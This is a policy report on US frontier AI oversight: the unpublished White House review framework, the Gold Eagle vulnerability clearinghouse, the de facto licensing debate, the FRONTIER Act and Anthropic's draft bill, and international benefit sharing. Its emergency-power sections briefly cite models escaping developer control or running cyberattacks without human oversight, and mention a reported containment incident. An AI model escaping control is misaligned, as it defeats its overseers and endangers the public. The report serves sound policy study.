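On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the test of hacking ability but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to see the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Staff from leading AI companies went over the document at the White House the next day.

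The public's information about the framework comes from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Several officials, rather than one office, will carry out each review. They want models that are nearly ready for release and will keep them in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them.

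The framework also limits employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, a company would have to restrict internal use of its newest model for up to a month. Many earlier governance proposals overlooked internal use.

Open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This spares smaller developers the burden of a review, and the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones anyway. But a review before release could do more good for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption also covers strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the US government would have had little chance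 of persuading their developers to submit them.

Some developers of open models dislike being exempt. They told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and that they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The briefings also left out most open-source developers, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a company that has read the rules can plan a release around them while its smaller competitors have to guess.

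Companies are also confused about how to become trusted partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which describes membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could qualify. By contrast, a security company applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can look up what evidence it needs.

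CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December. Officials also help review new applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's programme, but there is no published standard for the government's part in that decision either.

### Help for hospitals, banks and utilities

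The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. One purpose was to make security tools and services easier to get for organisations that run critical infrastructure, including utilities, small banks and hospitals in rural areas, as well as for state and local governments. "Where appropriate", CISA may also help them get covered frontier models.

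This is more generous than IAPS's plan, which would have turned away utilities with weak security and helped their suppliers instead. A hospital that cannot protect its own passwords would be a risky place to put a restricted model. The words "where appropriate" let CISA offer such a hospital a service instead of the model, such as testing its network and telling it what to repair.

The order does little to fund this help. Only Congress can provide new money, so the order directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could fund the development of AI tools for finding flaws. Those grants would go to toolmakers, but a rural hospital may mainly need someone to install the fixes. The order also expands hiring of security specialists, but through a federal programme. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so CISA can advise a local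 water company but cannot use a directive to make it improve its security.

There is no target for how many hospitals, banks or utilities should receive help, or by when. A shortlist of about 20 companies, like the one for GPT-5.6, leaves little room for small local operators, most of which will be able to benefit only by receiving repaired software.

### Gold Eagle

The order's clearinghouse is meant to deliver those repairs. The order assigns it to the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse should find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first, help distribute the patches, and keep different groups from scanning the same software. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

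The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* dates the launch to 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. According to the law firm, anyone may report a flaw, and fixes are posted publicly. A utility therefore doesn't have to be a trusted partner, or even American, to use the fixes. WaterISAC told water utilities about the launch two days later in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

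Gold Eagle runs inside VINCE, the platform CISA already used to handle reports of flaws, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. It sorts incoming reports, and CISA describes it as a supplement to private efforts. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that spots duplicate reports and helps check whether a flaw is real, according to Jamison (2026), *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

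These jobs are useful, because Project Glasswing's open-source scan produced thousands of unchecked reports and many duplicates. But the biggest delay there was in repair, which sorting reports does less to speed up. Suppose that removing duplicates cut the flow of new reports from Anthropic's scan by a fifth, from about 650 a month to 520. If maintainers kept patching about 100 a month, the backlog would still grow by 420 a month instead of 550. Gold Eagle could even lengthen the queue, since CISA also calls it an additional source of reports "at scale".

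Ranking the flaws may therefore help more than counting them correctly. If maintainers can fix only 100 flaws a month, they need to know which ones are most urgent. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. A small hospital could benefit from a short, reliable list of urgent repairs even if the total number of patches stayed the same.

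It is unknown whether Gold Eagle has delivered any of this. The White House announced in July that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. As of early December, officials appear not to have published any count of flaws confirmed, flaws patched or patches installed. Anthropic's public dashboard, which critics used to attack Glasswing, is more informative.

A bank could also expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by telling Gold Eagle about its weaknesses, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. IAPS had expected clients of a government testing service to fear the same consequences. If this fear stops banks from reporting flaws, the clearinghouse will miss some in the systems it was meant to protect.

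A second worry is that the NSA could use reported flaws for its own attacks instead of having them repaired, as it did for years with the EternalBlue flaw. The order gives the agency a role in the clearinghouse but has no rule against this. Public posting of fixes gives some reassurance, but it doesn't show which reported flaws are still waiting to be fixed.

Finally, a store of unrepaired flaws is itself worth stealing. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted at the launch that the government had not said who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect the data. These questions had become more pressing by December, because hackers had breached a system at the Treasury, which is in charge of forming the clearinghouse. The breach is not known to have involved Gold Eagle. Bank regulators had to defend their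 own security to Congress afterwards, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026).

### Is it licensing in all but name?

Critics on both left and right call the government's control over new models de facto licensing. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step creates a licence but argues that together they do, because the administration sets the standards for a model and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any other developer that refuses a request. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was heading for something more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor's policy.

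The table compares the order and its use so far with the usual features of a licence such as the certificate a US laboratory needs to hold dangerous pathogens.

| Feature of a licence | In the order | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids acting without one | No | No general ban, but the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models |
| A public authority decides | The NSA designates models; developers share in choosing partners | Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, then gave a "green light" |
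| Applicants can read the criteria | No, the test is classified | No, the framework is unpublished |
| The holder can rely on it until it expires or the authority revokes it | No such protection | Anthropic lost the right to serve foreign users three days after releasing Fable 5 |
| A refused applicant can appeal | No enforceable rights | No known procedure |

The first row shows the most important legal difference. It is illegal for a laboratory to keep anthrax without registering, but a developer can legally ignore the framework. The framework has no process for developers of open-weight models, so the criticism that it amounts to licensing is wrong in their case.

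It is much closer to the truth for the leading closed developers. OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed its plan when officials asked, and waited for their approval. It had seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier, and the head of the export control bureau has since hinted at using such powers again. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to influence the framework while officials were still writing it. A developer could test how voluntary the framework is by releasing a covered model without submitting it, but none is known to have tried.

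The administration replies that it has done the opposite of licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet published with the order, stresses the clause against mandatory licensing, describes the government as working alongside industry, and says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". In July, CNBC reported that officials were dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official responded that the White House does not grant approval for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

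The first reply is a correct reading of the order. The official's answer is hard to reconcile with the go-ahead OpenAI described, unless the official meant only that OpenAI could legally have proceeded without it. Choosing early users always means picking winners to some extent, since about 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before their competitors did.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* goes further and says the government uses Gold Eagle to control partner lists. The official announcement does not support this. It assigns the clearinghouse to handle flaws and does not mention choosing users, so the evidence for de facto licensing comes from the GPT-5.6 release and the export order.

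The arrangement differs from a real licence mainly in lacking protection for the companies subject to it. The pathogen programme publishes how many people it refuses (18 in 2024), but there is no public count of the companies that have sought to become trusted partners and failed. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican Party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it, and the secrecy could hide it.

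The critics want different remedies. Thierer objects to the burden of controls, so publishing the framework would answer only part of his complaint. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee the most advanced models publicly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would strengthen the order by asking for evidence that others can verify. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant presidents that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

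## Proposals to license AI by statute

Congress could replace the informal arrangements between the White House and AI companies with a licensing law. Such a law could cover four activities, and people who argue about "licensing AI" often mean different ones.

| Activity | Who needs the licence | What is illegal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The developer | Training a model above a certain size or ability |
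| Releasing | The developer | Offering a finished model to anyone else |
| Using | The customer | Operating a restricted model |
| Auditing | The auditor | Carrying out the safety checks the law requires |

A licence to build applies earliest, so it can also address dangers inside the company, such as theft of a model's weights. A licence to release leaves developers free to train any model and use it themselves. A licence to use is closest to the US rules on pathogens, because it could give a vaccine laboratory access to a model that the public could not get. A licence to audit does not restrict access to a model, but it affects how far outsiders can trust a developer's claims about it.

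Registration rules and blocking powers resemble licensing but are weaker. A company must file its details under a registration rule, but officials cannot turn the company down. Under a blocking power, a company may go ahead unless an official stops it.

### The debate of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the building and release of AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before release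 and report harmful incidents.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. It also discussed licences for developing and deploying the most capable models. Anthropic (2023) made a more limited proposal for a confidential register of large training runs and stronger outside auditors, neither of which would have required developers to wait for permission. None of these proposals would have required users to hold a licence.

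Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, opposed licensing developers in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They doubted that governments could enforce it, because malicious developers would not apply. Officials could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, but as training gets cheaper, they would have to monitor more computers in more countries. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

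Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. Thousands of apps would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might face the same software everywhere. The companies would gain influence over public opinion and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They instead wanted a wide range of academics, companies and non-profits to build and test advanced models.

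Supporters replied that a licence could apply only to the most expensive models, which few companies could afford to build anyway and which need data centres too large to hide. Altman said the rules should spare start-ups and open-source developers. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could reduce competition and let large companies capture the regulator, but they did not expect self-regulation to be enough for the most dangerous models.

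Later events have strengthened the objection that licences for building AI are hard to enforce. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published an open-weight rival to Claude Mythos 5 within five months. An American licence would not have bound Moonshot, so it might have delayed the spread of such models by months rather than years. But Moonshot's success is little evidence of cheap training, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern. Leading models are still expensive to develop, and the developers outside the reach of American licensing were well-funded foreign rivals.

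Enforcement is much easier when an American company hosts the model. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June. The objection is therefore weaker against licences for releasing or using such models.

The evidence on market concentration is less clear. Congress passed no licensing law, yet only about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and only about 20 customers had access to GPT-5.6 in late June. Companies and officials chose these users without published rules. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that requiring licences to build such models would have left even fewer companies able to offer them.

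### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers of these models into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

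| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

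Under the bill, a large developer may not build, release or run a frontier model unless it files a statement each year and pays a fee. The statement gives the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. Officials have no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement, so the requirement is a form of registration, although it resembles a licence because companies may not operate without it. The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

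*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the public register as a way to see who is working at the frontier. But some developers could escape registration, because a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. A start-up that spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

The computing threshold has a similar weakness. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, the law would not cover those models unless Congress amended it. But unlike the White House framework, the bill does not exempt open-weight models.

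### Licensing the assessors

The bill requires a large developer to have an outside auditor check each year whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor must be competent and have no financial stake in the company, but does not need a licence. A very large developer must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

To get a licence, an assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate testing plan. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the assessor loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. The assessor also loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule gives assessors a reason to report problems even though developers are their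 clients.

Assessors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition does not limit these benefits to the model's users, so an assessor could count software fixes that help people who don't use the model. But the bill doesn't include a method for weighing millions of small benefits against a slight chance of disaster, so two competent assessors could easily disagree.

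An assessor can recommend corrections but cannot stop a release. The developer has 14 days to respond, and the assessor then gives an opinion on the response. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to report, but not for failing to meet the standard, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the assessor believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

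A licensed assessor would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had checked. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove to a high standard. Immunity may persuade more firms to take on the work, but the main penalty for a careless assessment would then be losing the licence.

### Emergency orders

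The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by escaping control.

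The limit to single incidents matters for hacking. If criminals used a model to attack 1,000 small companies separately and did $2 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but none of the attacks would reach the threshold.

An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
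2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal court in Washington.

Every order must describe the danger, any correction that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary must send a copy to Congress within three days. These rules would have been a clear improvement on Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which gave Anthropic no details of the security concern and no end date.

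The bill would not have given Anthropic prompt court review, because it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit, so the Secretary could have imposed and lifted them without any ordinary court review. The Secretary also appoints the officer who conducts the hearing. The duty to publish orders covers only final ones, so customers cut off by a provisional order might never see the reasons for it.

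The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out using export law this way, but Lutnick had cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the bill's limit on using export law did not apply.

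### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is not law, and it does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed in August for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, so the details of the July text may change.

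The July bill grew out of a longer June draft by the same two sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity. The draft already had licensed assessors, but its table of contents lists no emergency power over models. The July bill also added the register and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the July version the strongest proposal so far.

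The June draft included support for people who maintain critical open-source software, but it would reportedly give only entities based in the United States access to bug-hunting models. That limit would suit open-source software poorly. American companies depend on the curl library, for example, but its lead developer lives in Sweden. Someone in the United States could still search curl's code and send the developer the results, but the person best able to spot a false alarm would not have the model.

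The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 18 September, comes closer to licensing releases. It would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before releasing them. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the NSA would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mandatory review would end the voluntary approach of the president's June order. The review would amount to a licence only if the NSA could also refuse a release, and Mills describes no such power.

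### Anthropic's case for a blocking power

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before Lutnick's letter, goes well beyond the register the company proposed in 2023. It argues that government should have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties tied to their global revenue.

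Anthropic's objection to the June export order was therefore consistent with its policy. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Just Security gives a good reason for such a power, which is that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the next one may be less careful than Anthropic.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it had offered members of Congress a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register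 with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*), while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and a court review the decision later. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies better against a mistaken or political order, but it could delay action in a real emergency, especially if a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

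Neely warns that a company writing its own rules will tend to set a standard it can meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Narayanan and Kapoor had given a similar warning about licensing in general. The thresholds offer little support for this suspicion, since the figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in the FRONTIER Act and the June draft, and Bot Mutiny notes that the language follows California's law. But the rules on who must prove what, and on how near a danger must be to count as "imminent", could favour developers more.

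Some opponents of licensing also want a statute. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* rejects the kind of pre-release approval that the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, but calls on Congress to replace improvised orders with clear standards under civilian control.

### What a licence for users would need

None of these bills would create a licence for users. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, with a clause that lets an emergency order apply to particular people, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could, for instance, close a model to the public but leave it open to named hospitals and security firms. Such an order would resemble Lutnick's letter of 26 June. The bill has no criteria for choosing which organisations keep access and no way for an organisation to apply.

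A fair licence for users would need at least published criteria, written reasons for a refusal, a deadline for decisions, an appeal, a renewal procedure, and rules for revoking the licence. The FRONTIER Act includes many of these, but they apply to assessors and developers rather than users.

| Element | Assessor's licence | Emergency order against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Yes: independence and an adequate plan | Yes: imminent catastrophic risk |
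| Written reasons | No specific duty to explain a refusal | Yes |
| Deadline | None for deciding an application | 30 days for a hearing; 14 days for a request to lift the order |
| Appeal | No special procedure | Hearing, then court once the order is final |
| Renewal | No fixed term | Every 90 days, on a new finding |
| Revocation | Yes, on listed grounds | The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed |

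Customers get none of the rights in the last column. Only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. A company such as Legion LegalTech, which had built Fable 5 into its products, might be able to challenge a final order in court, but it would have no say during the first 45 days.

If Congress created a federal licence for users, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, would fill some of the gaps. It requires agencies to handle licence applications within a reasonable time and to give brief reasons for most refusals. Except in urgent or wilful cases, an agency must also warn licence holders and let them correct a problem before revoking a licence. An AI company that picks its own users has none of these duties.

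A "reasonable time" could still be too long for software security. Suppose an agency took two weeks to refuse a security firm's application and another 30 days to decide its appeal. Even if the firm won the appeal, it would have lost 44 days, about a quarter of a six-month head start over attackers. Congress could set shorter deadlines for defensive work, or let the firm use a less dangerous version of the model while it waited.

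AI licences would need a different renewal process from the three-year pathogen certificate, because a licence for one model would be out of date within months. A licence for a type of work, such as testing power grids, could carry over to the next model unless that model crossed a new danger threshold. The agency would also need the power to suspend a user immediately and hold the revocation hearing afterwards, because a malicious user could do serious damage during a notice period.

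States might also try to license users. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this clause is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Act would still leave states free to regulate how people use AI. California could perhaps require a licence for anyone who uses a model to write exploits, but it would struggle to enforce the rule if it could not make developers check the licences.

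Even a well-designed licence would give its holder only permission to use a model. Anthropic or OpenAI could still refuse to sell access to a licensed firm, or charge more than the firm could pay. To ensure that licensed users get access, Congress would have to require developers to serve them on published terms, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

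## Sharing benefits between countries without sharing the system

Companies in the United States and China build the strongest AI systems. Most other countries don't decide who can use these systems, and few of the chosen users are theirs. Anthropic has given organisations from more than 15 countries access to Claude Mythos, but their governments had no right to that access. Most governments also have little influence on the rules for AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN count of seven international agreements and declarations on AI. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

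Countries without access to the systems could still share in what the systems produce. A Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Dennis and colleagues describes ways to do this. Little of this has happened so far, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025) that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for it.

### What a country could receive

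Dennis and colleagues describe three things that rich countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI (such as computing power, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. The paper has no separate category for finished results, such as software patches and medicines, but they belong in the comparison. The risk ratings in the table are approximate because the paper discusses the risks without scoring each option.

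| What the country receives | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, if there are enough to train a strong model | No |
| Computing power through the cloud | Lower, if the provider checks its use | Yes |
| Training methods | High | No |
| Model weights | High for a dangerous model | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Depends on safeguards and vetting | Yes |
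| Narrow tools, such as one for diagnosing crop disease | Usually low | Only if the giver hosts them |
| Money | Low, though it can buy chips | Only future payments |
| Finished results | Usually low | No |

Hosted access is less reliable for the recipient because the provider can end it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on a foreign model for public services and then face a threat to cut off its access. Money already paid and results already delivered avoid this problem, since a hospital keeps a medicine or a software patch even if relations between the two governments break down.

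Money may also be more useful to a country than access to AI. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Price is another barrier. In early 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens cost $18 on one leading Claude model, equal to 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At the launch price of Claude Mythos Preview, the same use would cost $150, or nearly a month and a half of output per person in Ethiopia, so permission to use the model would be worth little there without a subsidy.

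### Why a government would share, and why it might stop

One motive for sharing is to speed up growth in poorer countries and help workers whose jobs AI replaces. Another is to let countries develop and regulate technology in their own way, which is a reason to share resources rather than money. Governments with leading AI industries can also use sharing strategically to win customers for their companies, reward allies, or persuade other states to follow safety rules in exchange for benefits.

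These motives can conflict. A government that shares to gain influence may welcome the dependence that a recipient fears. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Strategic sharing may last longer than charity while the giver's interests stay the same, but it does not protect the recipient when those interests change.

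Rich countries also have a poor record of voluntary giving. The UN asks them to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. They also point out that benefit sharing may be unnecessary where markets spread cheap AI anyway. That argument is good for ordinary chatbots but weak for a model that its developer refuses to sell.

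Doubt about whether payments will continue can make a generous offer of shared benefits worth refusing. Suppose a country could earn $1 billion a year from its own AI industry and gives this up permanently in return for $2 billion a year in shared benefits. Over ten years it gives up $10 billion and should receive $20 billion. If there is a 10% chance each year that the other side stops paying for good, the expected total falls to about $11.7 billion. At 20% it falls to about $7.1 billion, which is less than the country would give up, so it should refuse. It could accept more safely if it received some of the money in advance, or if it could restart its own industry when the payments stopped.

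### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower promised that the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting the danger from weapons. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the speech laid the foundation for later institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined these two aims. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

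Most countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept that promise. About 191 states have joined the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five of those nine as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, while North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

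The nuclear powers have a weaker record. None of the five has disarmed, though the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The IAEA helps poorer members with cancer treatment, farming and nuclear power, but pays for much of this from voluntary contributions. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think such programmes have fallen short of their aims. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty. Countries that had given up weapons to gain access to nuclear trade could fairly complain that India got access while keeping its own.

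Sharing nuclear technology also helped to spread weapons. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI developer that hands over model weights for medical research would face a similar risk, because the recipient can use them for something else.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan supplies a product instead. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. A country that buys its fuel abroad doesn't need such a plant, though a supplier could cut it off in a political dispute. The IAEA therefore keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes, which it finished stocking in 2019. Donors contributed about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A country whose normal supply fails can buy from the bank at market prices,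 provided it has complied with inspections, and it doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

This promise is unusually credible because the donors have already paid and an international agency owns the fuel. But the reserve would keep only one large reactor running for about three years, and the world has more than 400 reactors. It could help one country that a supplier had cut off, but not dozens cut off at once. No country is known to have used it, so nobody has tested how quickly it would deliver.

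### Flu samples in exchange for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's laboratories. Companies could use the samples to develop vaccines, and Indonesia feared it would be unable to buy those vaccines in a pandemic. Its refusal made the virus harder for everyone to track. After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

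The exchange works like this:

1. Countries send samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates.
2. Companies that use the network pay a total of $28 million a year, originally about half of its estimated running costs. WHO spends most of this on helping countries prepare.
3. A vaccine maker that wants virus material signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price.

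By about 2019 these contracts covered roughly 400 million doses, about five times the 78 million donated doses that WHO delivered to 77 countries in the 2009 flu pandemic, before the framework existed. At two doses per person, they would protect 200 million people, or about 2.5% of the world's population. This would be enough for many health workers and vulnerable people but far too little for whole countries.

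The companies' payments have given countries a steady benefit between pandemics. The promise of vaccines is untested, because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. The framework also covers only physical samples, so a company may be able to avoid it by making a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence. A contract with a company also does not bind its government. In spring 2021, during a severe COVID-19 outbreak, India suspended most vaccine exports, and the international programme for poorer countries lost its main supplier. The US order of June 2026 similarly prevented Anthropic from serving foreign partners it had already accepted.

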